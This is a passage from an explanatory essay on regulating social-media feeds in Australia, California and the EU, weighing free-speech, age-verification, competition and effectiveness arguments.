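This kind of over-caution underlies one free-speech objection. GeekRadar reports that Australia's opposition thought the penalties could lead platforms to restrict lawful speech. The risk is real for a duty to prevent harm, because the platform has to judge content, and leaving up harmful content costs it far more than removing lawful speech. The risk is much smaller for a rule that only gives users a choice of feed, because that rule applies the same way whatever a post is about.

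The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that California's law violates teenagers' rights as readers by stopping them from receiving other people's posts (Mackey, 2026, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*). Supporters can answer that every post stays available through search, but search is little help to a teenager who doesn't know what to look for, such as one who has never heard of a support group for their illness. An age limit also requires platforms to find out who is a child, so adults may have to prove their age.

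Rules can also harm competition, because a large company can afford risk assessments and lawyers more easily than a new one. The EU reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for the largest platforms. Feeds limited to followed accounts could still protect established creators from newcomers. Requiring platforms to allow third-party feeds would help competition more than requiring them to offer a chronological one.

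The evidence on effectiveness is less favourable to regulators. Switching people to chronological or less personalised feeds has usually reduced their use without measurably improving their mental health or political attitudes. In Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026), health researcher Brooke Nickel welcomes Australia's plan as protection against misleading health claims, but untrustworthy content increased on Facebook's chronological feed, which is a reason to doubt this. Supporters can fairly reply that those experiments changed individuals' feeds but not creators' incentives. Australia could test this by introducing the prompt in randomly chosen regions first and comparing both what local creators post and what users see.
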